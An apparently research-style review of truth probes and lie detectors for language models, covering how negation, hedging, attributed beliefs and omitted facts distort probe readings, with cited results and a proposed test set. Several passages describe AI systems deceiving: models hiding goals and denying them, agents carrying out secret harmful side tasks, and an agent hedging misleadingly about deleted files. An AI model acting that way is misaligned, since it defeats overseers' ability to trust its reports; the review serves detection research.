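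Hedging and confidence are also separate in a model's activations. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared questions that a model answered with strong hedges to questions that it answered flatly. They averaged the activations at the end of the questions in each group, then subtracted the flat group's average from the hedged group's. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made its answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged. But the amount of hedging correlated only moderately with how much the meaning of the model's sampled answers varied. The average correlation was 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 for Mistral-7B, and on one set of questions about obscure facts it was 0.05 for Llama.

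When Ji and colleagues used the direction to bring the two closer together, confident wrong answers from the Llama model fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Their direction concerns hedges the model is about to write, and they did not test whether it responds to hedges in text the model reads. *U-Space* (2026) finds separate directions for four categories of a model's own uncertainty, and steering along them can induce it.

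A high probe reading on a hedged answer is therefore not necessarily an error, since the model may have hedged a claim it was confident in. A model can also hedge in order to mislead, which is a problem for lie detectors.

### Claims attributed to others

"Some doctors believe that the patient has pneumonia" can be true even if the patient is healthy, because it is about what the doctors believe, and the writer may not be committed to the diagnosis. But "I believe the patient has pneumonia" is an ordinary hedge, since the writer supports the claim with some reservation. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) classifies such expressions by their form, source of evidence, strength and tone, all of which can change how people interpret a claim.

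Linguists have annotated texts for these differences in a collection called FactBank, which records, for each event, whether the author or someone else presents it as fact. According to *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), language models do poorly on that task. The paper's title describes a practical consequence, an automatic judge blaming AI agents for false claims they had only reported.

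Models also confuse whether someone holds a belief with whether the belief is true. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?". The models answered "no" more often when X was false, although the right answer is "yes" either way. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) attributes such errors partly to fact-checking, which is generally useful but interferes here.

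Limited evidence from probes suggests that a model's activations can represent whether people believe a claim separately from whether it is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people believed in a past era from falsehoods that they did not believe. The probe's direction was almost at right angles to that of an ordinary truth probe, so a truth probe need not give a false claim a high reading just because many people believed it. The statements were not introduced by a phrase such as "Some doctors believe…", so the result doesn't show how a truth probe reads claims hedged in that way.

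### What can be inferred without a direct test

A hedge could affect a truth probe in several ways. Suppose the probe's total, before the sigmoid, is 3 for a plain true claim and −3 for a plain false one. The table shows its readings when the claims are hedged.

| Effect of the hedge on the total | True core claim | False core claim | AUROC on hedged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
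| subtracts 1 from both | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1 |
| halves both | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 |
| reduces both to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| halves both and reverses their signs | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 |

The AUROC is the same in the first three rows, but the hedge leaves the probe's reading unchanged only in the first. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to compare the reading of each claim with and without the hedge. In the fourth row, the probe's reading could reflect the writer's commitment, or it could have lost the information about whether the claim is true.

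For "may" and "possibly", the first three rows seem most likely. These words leave the associations between the other words in place, and the models that van de Sande and colleagues tested usually judged a hedged falsehood by its core claim. Hedges that work like negation, such as "unlikely", could cause the same reversals as "not" in some models and layers. These are guesses from indirect evidence, and even the results for "not" differ between models.

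The guess about "may" also applies only to facts the model could have learned. A model has no stored knowledge of whether a particular patient has pneumonia, so the probe's reading must come from the note, from how common the illness is, or from the wording of the claim. If the probe is as insensitive to denials as those Schouten and colleagues tested on picture descriptions, it may well give "The patient has pneumonia" nearly the same reading after a note of "possible pneumonia" as after a note of "pneumonia".

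## Can a probe tell false, stated to be absent, not mentioned and unknown apart?

A truth probe with two labels can't, because it has no label for an undecided claim. Probes with a third label can separate claims about invented things from true and false ones, but no published study seems to have tested a probe on all four of these cases:

| Case | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False | "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina" | zolpidem is a sleeping pill |
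| Stated to be absent | "The patient has a fever" | the note reads "no fever" |
| Not mentioned | "The patient has diabetes" | the note is silent about diabetes |
| Unknown | "The new drug treats asthma" | the drug came out after the model's training ended |

The label "false" depends on the world, "stated to be absent" and "not mentioned" depend on the text, and "unknown" depends on what the model has learned. A claim can fit several labels at once. If a patient doesn't have diabetes and the note doesn't mention it, "The patient has diabetes" is false, not mentioned, and unknown to the model. The tester therefore has to decide whether to judge a claim against the world, the text or what the model has learned before labeling it.

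### When silence means "no"

A text can sometimes answer a question by leaving something out. If a drug label lists every condition that rules out the drug, and asthma is not on the list, the answer to "Does the label rule out this drug for people with asthma?" is no. If the label lists only the most important conditions, the absence of asthma does not answer the question.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a precise rule for this. Let $S(q)$ be everything the question asks about and $S(E)$ everything the source covers. If the source doesn't mention the thing in question, the answer "no" is justified only when the source is complete for $S(E)$ and

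$$S(q) \subseteq S(E)$$

A list can therefore be complete and still not cover the claim in question. For example, a full section on heart-related warnings doesn't show whether the label warns about liver damage.

Most clinical notes list only some of a patient's conditions and symptoms. A note about a sprained ankle may leave out the patient's diabetes because it had no bearing on the visit. Doctors write "no fever" because a reader couldn't infer it from a note that didn't mention fever.

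### Why a two-class probe has to choose

A two-class probe has to label every undecided claim true or false. Its training includes no undecided claims, so nothing ensures that its readings on them will be close to 0.5. For example, Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, used claims that annotators had checked against Wikipedia and, to keep the labels binary, left out those with insufficient evidence.

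Suppose that true statements have the activation (2, 0), false ones (−2, 0) and undecided ones (1, 3). A probe trained on the true and false statements might learn the weights (2, 0). The weighted sum for an undecided statement is then 2, which the sigmoid turns into a reading of 0.88. The second number in the activation separates undecided statements from the other two kinds, but its weight is zero because it didn't help tell true from false in training.

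### A probe with three classes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning) that has a third class, "neither". It also learns from every token of a statement instead of only the last. The label belongs to the whole statement, so the training has to work out which tokens carry the signal. For the "is true" part of the probe, it does this as follows:

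1. Each statement becomes a "bag" of activations, one per token. In a true statement, at least one token should carry the signal. In all other statements, none should.
2. A first linear classifier learns from these bags and gives every token a score.
3. A token counts as a positive example only if it has one of the highest scores and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens count as negative examples.
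4. A second linear classifier learns from the individual tokens with their new labels.

The researchers trained "is false" and "is neither" classifiers in the same way. If $g_k$ is the score from classifier $k$, the probability of each class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k g_k + \beta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j g_j + \beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are fitted constants. All three probabilities can now vary, so a low probability of "true" no longer implies a high probability of "false".

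These probabilities could still be overconfident, so the probe also uses conformal prediction. This method sets aside some labelled statements and measures how poorly the correct label fits the probe's scores on each. For a new statement, it rules out any label that fits as poorly as the correct label did on, for example, the worst-fitting 10% of those statements. The remaining labels include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided the new statements resemble the ones set aside. One remaining label is a confident answer, several mean the probe is uncertain, and none means the statement is too unusual to classify.

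Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, with 6,900 to 8,500 statements each. About half the statements contain "not". The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

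For comparison, the researchers added conformal prediction to three two-class probes so that they could abstain. One was TTPD, which learns truth and polarity together. A statement counted as "neither" unless the method chose exactly one of "true" and "false". The two-class probes still often labelled invented claims "true" or "false" with confidence. An ordinary three-class probe on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on these claims, so most of the improvement on undecided claims came from the third class. Using all the tokens helped mainly when the probe had to score a whole sentence or work on a new subject.

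### Are truth and falsehood mirror images?

The effective rank of sAwMIL's "is true" and "is false" directions was 1.93. It would be 1 if the directions were exact opposites and 2 if they were fully independent. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

The toy activations suggest a different explanation. Their true and false statements are exact mirror images, at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A difference-in-means classifier for "is true" compares (2, 0) with the average of the other two groups, (−0.5, 1.5), which gives the direction (2.5, −1.5). The classifier for "is false" has the direction (−3.5, −1.5). The cosine between them is only −0.59, because both directions also have to point away from the undecided statements. A cosine above −1 is therefore expected whenever undecided claims have their own position in activation space, so it is better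 evidence for a third signal than for an asymmetry between truth and falsehood.

It is not yet known whether models use the third signal. The researchers moved activations along several directions and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct completion than the probability of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "is true" direction, 0.411 for TTPD's and 0.155 for a difference-in-means direction. The researchers did not run this test on the "is neither" direction.

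### Relabelling the undecided claims

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used sAwMIL to test how much the boundary between "true" and "not true" depends on how undecided claims are labelled. They first trained a probe with all undecided claims labelled "not true". They then relabelled one group of these claims "true", retrained the probe and counted how many true statements the new probe classified differently. The activations stayed the same throughout.

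One group of statements used invented names. Another came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (Bikini Bottom is the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob). The control was a set of random activations with the same averages and spread as real ones. The table gives the share of true statements whose label changed, across 16 models.

| Subject | Invented names counted as true | Fiction counted as true | Random activations counted as true |
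|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word meanings | 40.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |

(Dies and colleagues give 8.2% for fictional words, but their counts work out at 9.0%.)

For statements about word meanings, most of the changes were from accepted to rejected. The second probe rejected 3,233 (47%) of the 6,915 true statements that the first had accepted. Its truth direction was often almost at right angles to the first probe's.

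Distances between activations help explain why invented and fictional claims affect a probe differently. Dies and colleagues found that, for cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. Because fictional claims lie so far away, a probe can label them true without changing how it classifies ordinary facts. Relabelling invented claims can shift the probe's boundary, since they lie among the true and false statements.

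Group sizes also matter. The word dataset has 3,500 invented statements but only 2,469 true ones, so most of the examples labelled "true" for the second probe were invented. The invented statements also outnumbered the fictional ones in every dataset. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the medical groups were similar in size (1,000 and 804) but their effects differed by a factor of nine.

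The 40.6% figure seems unreliable, however, because in a later version of the study the second probe rejected fewer than 10% of the previously accepted true statements in almost every case. Invented names still tended to cause more changes than fiction did for medicines and words, but this was no longer clear for cities.

### What does "neither" stand for?

In these experiments, "neither" means that a claim is about something invented. Such a claim differs from one that is not yet decided, such as whether a patient now in intensive care will recover, and from one whose answer the model never learned. No evidence could show where the city of Staakess is, because it doesn't exist. One could argue that "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" is true for that reason, though the dataset labels it "neither".

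The third signal may therefore just be unfamiliarity. Every "neither" statement in the three-class experiment contains invented names, so a probe that detected unfamiliar names would do well on all three datasets. The spelling probably doesn't reveal which names are invented, since Dies and colleagues found nearly the same frequencies of letter pairs in the true, false and invented statements. But the models assigned lower probabilities to the invented names than to real or fictional ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements are stand-ins and suggest testing with facts that became known only after a model was trained.

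There is better evidence that models represent whether they know the answer to a real question. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from just before the model began its answer. The probes separated questions the model knew from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts, with an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Predicting from the question's length or its subject's popularity gave an AUROC of at most 0.60, so the probes weren't relying only on obscure names. The test left out questions that a model answered correctly only sometimes, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

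A probe for unknown answers could complement a truth probe. It would indicate whether the model has any basis for judging a statement, while the truth probe would indicate whether the model judges it true or false. Nobody seems to have checked whether sAwMIL would put a true statement about a real but obscure town in its "neither" class.

### Finding what is missing from a text

A claim can also be undecided because the note doesn't mention it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can notice missing text. They gave each of 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked it to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to code.

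A short program could solve this task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 69.6%, both with extended reasoning. In a comparison using poems, three models each found inserted lines with an F1 of about 99.5%, but scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on deleted lines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which can select the positions of an inserted line but has none to select for a deleted one. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had deleted something. The average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

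This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. The comparison with insertions wasn't quite fair either, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would have stood out in a poem even without the original. The researchers didn't examine attention or activations directly.

These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a frontier model the ratio was about 1.5, but some of that improvement came from false alarms. On lists with a definite right answer, it reported omissions about as often when nothing was missing as when something was.

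### Complete and partial sources

A reader who notices that a text doesn't mention something must also judge whether the omission means "no". Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of questions to test this. Each pair repeats the same question with the same listed facts, none of which answers it. In one version, the source covers everything the question asks about, so the right answer is "no". In the other, the source is partial or covers too little, so the right answer is "unknown".

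| Model | "No" when the answer was unknown | "Unknown" when the answer was no | Both right, plain prompt | Both right, with rules and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% | 70.9% |

The first three columns of figures are for a plain prompt, with which all three models were too quick to answer "no" when the source didn't mention something. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, but not when the only clue to whether a source was complete was the kind of source it was. In those cases, the models answered "no" almost regardless of the source, and got both versions right in only 6% to 15% of pairs that compared a complete source with a partial one. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the labels came from the benchmark's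 design and not from human readers, who might disagree about which kinds of source are complete.

The models did better on real drug labels. With the rule and reasoning, they were right at least 94% of the time with the full warnings section and every time with only one part of it. With a plain prompt and only that part, Gemma answered "no" in about 90% of cases.

### Omissions in clinical notes

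AI scribes now write clinical notes from recorded consultations, and other models check the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether these checks catch missing facts. They took notes that matched their transcripts and made flawed copies, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering one in 202.

Fox and colleagues had eight versions of a model judge, with different instructions and scoring, read the transcript and a note. They measured how often each version scored the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. The rates were between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Two of the versions showed the same imbalance when they switched to a model from another company.

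In practice, a judge gets only one version of a note. At a tolerable rate of false alarms, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones. Rewording the prompt and combining several votes made little difference.

Asking a series of specific questions worked better than asking the open one. One system listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. It had a reasoning budget that the original eight designs lacked, which may explain part of the gain. Both methods still missed most of the omissions.

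Fox works for Composo, which uses such judges in its own product. The company has no obvious interest in showing that ordinary judges fail, but it might benefit from a new method that works. People may not share the judges' weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

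### What follows for truth probes

These tests measured the models' answers. The activations may hold information that doesn't show up in the answers, as seems to happen with negated facts in some base models, but nobody has shown this for missing facts.

The difficulty of finding an unnamed omission also may not apply to probes, because a tester supplies the claim. If "The patient has diabetes" follows a note, attention at the word "diabetes" can pick up related words anywhere in the note. If there are none, the activations could reflect their absence. This task is closer to checking one listed fact, where the clinical judges improved, than to identifying what is missing.

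*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) provides some evidence of such a trace. It used a difference in average activations to find a direction for questions that a given passage doesn't answer. The direction generalised across datasets better than existing methods, and moving activations along it made the model decline to answer. This direction should separate "not mentioned" from "stated to be absent", since a note that reads "no fever" answers the question "Does the patient have a fever?". Separating "stated to be absent" from "stated to be present" would take a second direction, such as a truth direction, because the note answers the question in both cases.

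The results on partial lists are more directly relevant to probes, because the question named the missing item, as a probe's test claim would, and the models still often answered "no". If their activations also represent unmentioned claims as false, a truth probe would give "The patient has diabetes" a low reading after a note that never mentions diabetes, and a tester who had labelled the claim "false" would count that reading as correct. An average reading near 0.5 wouldn't rule this out, because high readings on some claims could offset low readings on others.

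## Do lie detectors and honesty features inherit these errors?

A truth probe used as a lie detector inherits these errors. If its readings reverse on negated sentences, it will flag a model that correctly states "Paris is not in Spain" and miss one that knowingly states "Paris is not in France". Honesty features come from a different kind of training, so they won't necessarily share this error, but nobody seems to have checked. Most of the failures researchers have found in them have other causes, such as instructions and role-play.

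### Truth and honesty

A false statement can still be honest, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes and wants the listener to believe.

| Speaker and statement | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital tells a friend so | no | yes |
| A witness who once had personal Swiss bank accounts, asked about them, mentions only his company's account | yes | no |
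| An AI agent that saw every file disappear reports that "some files may be missing" | yes | no |
| Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital tells a friend, as a trick, that it is Canberra | yes | no |

The second example comes from a US perjury case, *Bronston v. United States*, which Berger discusses. In the third, the agent hedges far more than its confidence warrants, although the report contains no falsehood.

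A probe that tracked the facts perfectly would flag only the first row, which is the only honest one. A probe that tracked the speaker's beliefs would get the first and last rows right but miss the middle two, because those speakers believe what they say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that a feature that separates true from false statements, whoever produced them, isn't really a detector of strategic deception.

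### How an honesty feature is made

To train a truth probe, researchers vary the statement. To find an honesty feature, they usually keep the statement and vary the instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the standard recipe:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, or a deceptive one, making statements about the world.
2. Insert the same reply after both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
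3. Collect the activations at the reply's tokens, but leave out the last five, so that the probe can't learn whether the finished claim is true.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict which instruction the model received.

The two-direction formula for truth shows what this does to the negation problem. Suppose an honest instruction ($d = 1$) or a deceptive one ($d = -1$) simply adds a shift $d\,t_H$ to the activation. Each text appears with both instructions, so everything that depends only on the text cancels when we subtract the averages, and the learned direction is $t_H$. Its score on a new text is then

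$$t_H \cdot h = \text{constant} + \tau\,(t_H \cdot t_G) + \tau p\,(t_H \cdot t_P) + d\,|t_H|^2$$

The third term, which depends on the truth of the core claim, is the one that could make readings reverse under negation. It is zero if $t_H$ is at right angles to $t_P$. No published study seems to have measured that angle, so we don't know whether honesty features have this problem.

They have a different one, because the label records what the model was told to do, which may not be what it did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree in a game where the model can lie. If both instructions are equally common, and $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the rates at which the model lies under each, the agreement is

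$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

Suppose a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, the model's behavior matches the instruction 75% of the time. If it matched 100% of the time, the data couldn't distinguish a probe for lying from a probe for the instruction, just as affirmative sentences can't distinguish a probe for the truth of a statement from a probe for the truth of its core claim.

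*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared how well lie detectors identify deception that follows an instruction and deception that arises without one. The AUROCs for separating deception from truthful answers were 0.90 to 1.00 when the deception was instructed, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it was not.

The choice of instruction also has a large effect. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. With the default prompts, the AUROC was 0.374 on a test where models face pressure to deny facts they know. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. A probe trained with prompts about evasion reached 0.999 on artificial examples of evasion. Many of the other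 probes also scored well on those examples, so the examples may have been easy, and the score may not show that the probe can detect misleading hedges.

### Misleading answers without a false statement

Berger tested whether truth probes catch deception when the answer isn't false, using 97 questions that each had an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer. For "What is the diet of a hippopotamus?", the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. One set of probes was trained on bare true and false statements, and the other on the same kind of statements placed after a question. The table shows how often each probe flagged each kind of answer.

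| Model | Probe's training and test format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | bare statement | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | after a question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | bare statement | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | after a question | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | bare statement | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | after a question | 65% | 82% | 19% |

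Berger concludes that truth probes have a blind spot for misleading answers and that training on dialogue reduces it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results for bare statements need a different interpretation. Without the question, a true sentence about African predators doesn't mislead anyone, so a truth probe that flags it has made an error. The probes flagged about half of such sentences, two to three times the rate for honest answers, which suggests that they were reacting to something in the sentences' wording or content.

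Hedging may contribute to this result. One of the sample answers Berger showed the models was that the manta ray "appears to fly" through its surroundings. But Berger doesn't report separate results for hedged answers, so the experiment is direct evidence about misleading truths but only suggestive evidence about hedges. The high rates after a question are also ambiguous, since a probe could have flagged an answer for not addressing the question.

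More realistic tasks provide little evidence about deceptive hedging because it rarely occurs in them. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, with obstacles or conflicting instructions. An automatic judge compared the models' reports with what they had done. Of the 414 deceptive cases it sorted by type, 343 were explicit falsehoods, 69 left out something important, and only two used evasive or downplaying wording.

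A probe for the explicit falsehoods reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 19% of the falsehoods at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. Since 37 of the 39 deceptive cases in the probe test were explicit falsehoods, the scores provide almost no evidence of how well the probe detects evasive hedges. The activations also came from another model that read the agents' transcripts, so they couldn't contain information that only the original agent had.

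### Asking "Did you lie?"

Another kind of detector adds a question after the model's answer and probes the reply. Cooney trained such a probe on the activation at the "yes" or "no" that follows "Did you lie in the last message?". The training data included examples of models lying and then either confessing or denying it.

Cooney ran one of the few tests that varied polarity, in this case the polarity of the question. A "yes" to "Did you lie?" means the opposite of a "yes" to "Were you being honest with that response?". Cooney trained a probe for each question, plus one for "Was the answer you just gave truthful?". The median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82 for the first question and 0.79 for the other two. The ranking of the questions varied from model to model, so the difference may mean little.

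The result shows that a probe can work with either polarity when it has trained on that polarity. Training a probe on "Did you lie?" and testing it on "Were you being honest?" would be closer to the negation tests. If the probe had partly learned to detect "yes", its readings would tend to reverse. Cooney didn't run that test, and the questions used opposite words instead of "not".

A simpler probe built on the same idea shows that the sign of a probe's direction can be a problem. Its direction is the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" after "Are you being deceptive?". According to von Klinski and colleagues, its developers reversed the expected sign because that worked better in their tests. When von Klinski and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC ranged from 0.000 on one dataset to 0.956 on another.

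Cooney also tested detectors on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. Cooney checked that the models mentioned the hidden belief in their private reasoning, then asked them about it. The median balanced accuracy of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on these models. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

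Some of the drop comes from the cut-off. The instruction-trained probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, which would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. Negation could also have contributed. A typical lie in this test is a denial, such as "I don't have any information about your gender", but many of the honest answers are denials too, such as denying knowledge of the user's age. A detector that handled denials badly would do poorly here, but Cooney's test wasn't designed to separate the effects of negation from those of hidden beliefs.

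Training the whole model to detect lies didn't make it reliable on new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. They suspect the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. The labels may also be at fault, since a stronger model changed about a quarter of them on review.

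### Role-play and instructions

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted the character's false answers as lies because they contradicted what the model said as an assistant. A user who reads such an answer is exposed to the same falsehood as if the model had lied, though one could object that an actor isn't lying.

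In the original data, a probe could succeed by detecting the character's instructions, so the researchers also placed both answers after those instructions. In a third test, correctness conflicted with obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the two options were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

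| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Correct but disobedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare facts, affirmative and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Chat facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

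The first two probes had trained on negated sentences, yet they ranked nearly all the wrong answers that followed instructions above the correct ones. Balancing the training data for negation had removed one confound but left the correlation between following instructions and telling the truth. The last probe, which the researchers built, also trained on questions where the model was instructed to answer wrongly, which broke that correlation. Its perfect score on the last test is therefore unsurprising, but its success with the characters is better evidence that the remedy works.

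Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests for specific confounds but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

These results show the same kind of error as the negation tests, but they don't measure the effect of negation. Many of the questions contain "not", as in "Is the Earth a round globe, not a flat plane?", but von Klinski and colleagues report scores by character rather than by polarity. They also excluded hedging by instructing their automatic judge to reject hedged and conditional answers.

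### Better results with broader training

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the strongest positive results. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, about three quarters of which end with a follow-up question. After an accurate or inaccurate answer, for example, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply is "Yes" or "No":

| First answer | "Yes" is | "No" is |
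|---|---|---|
| accurate | true | false |
| inaccurate | false | true |

Neither the word "No" nor the first answer alone is enough to predict the label, so the probe has to combine them. Training on affirmative and negated sentences together relies on the same principle.

The researchers then tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. If a "not" or "may" in the transcript shifts both scores equally, the subtraction should cancel the shift, though the researchers didn't test this.

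The probes also detected lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text alone. For example, two models might deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them has it. The probes were tested on eight models with hidden goals, most of them from Cooney's study. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models and 0.63 for the weakest, possibly because that model didn't represent itself as having the goal. Asking the model if it had been truthful and comparing how strongly it favoured "Yes" or "No" worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

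Both sides of this comparison are denials, so it is good evidence that a detector can separate true denials from false ones. It doesn't show whether the detector treats denials and affirmations alike. The wording of the question mattered most in the smallest models. It changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 in a 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 in related models with 9 billion or more. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately excluded misleading but true statements from their target, so the success doesn't extend to Berger's cases.

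### False alarms caused by wording

No published study seems to report how often a lie detector flags honest answers because they contain a negation or a hedge. The nearest evidence is about an answer's style and setting. Natarajan and colleagues found that their default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about Boeing's aircraft from a model told to protect the company's reputation, perhaps because a lie would have suited the role better.

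Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on replies they labelled honest, although many were literally false. The replies included sarcasm, statements by characters with limited knowledge, and moves in a game of "Wrong Answers Only". Gupta and colleagues treat the false alarms as evidence that the probes respond to surface features.

The sarcastic replies are the closest to negation, because "yeah, right" reverses a sentence's meaning without using "not". One of them calls the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown", which is false as worded, though no listener would take it literally. Flagging it is correct for a truth probe but a false alarm for an honesty detector.

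## How can a probe be tested on negation, absence and hedging?

A good test needs sentences whose wording gives no clue to whether they are true. It also needs several measures, because each one misses some kinds of failure. The test proposed below combines published methods, but no published study seems to have run all of it. It works for any truth probe on a model whose activations are accessible, and 100 core claims are enough for a first run.

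### Eight kinds of sentence from 100 core claims

Take 50 cities in 50 different countries and sort them into 25 groups of two. Swapping the countries within a group gives four core claims:

- Paris is in France. (true)
- Madrid is in Spain. (true)
- Paris is in Spain. (false)
- Madrid is in France. (false)

Every name appears once in a true claim and once in a false one, so no single word reveals whether a claim is true. The tester should first ask the model plain questions about the cities and replace any group it gets wrong. Otherwise, a low score on negated sentences could come from a fact the model lacks rather than from the negation.

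Each core claim then appears with and without "not", and with and without "possibly". This extends a design by Vicidomini, in which every fact appears in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false). The result is 400 sentences of eight kinds, with 50 of each kind. The right label depends on what the tester wants the probe to track:

| Sentence | Is the core claim true? | Is it true without the hedge? | Is it true as worded, from someone who knows no geography? | Writer's commitment to the core claim |
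|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes | full |
| Paris is in Spain. | no | no | no | full |
| Paris is not in France. | yes | no | no | none |
| Paris is not in Spain. | no | yes | yes | none |
| Paris is possibly in France. | yes | yes | yes | partial |
| Paris is possibly in Spain. | no | no | yes | partial |
| Paris is possibly not in France. | yes | no | yes | partial |
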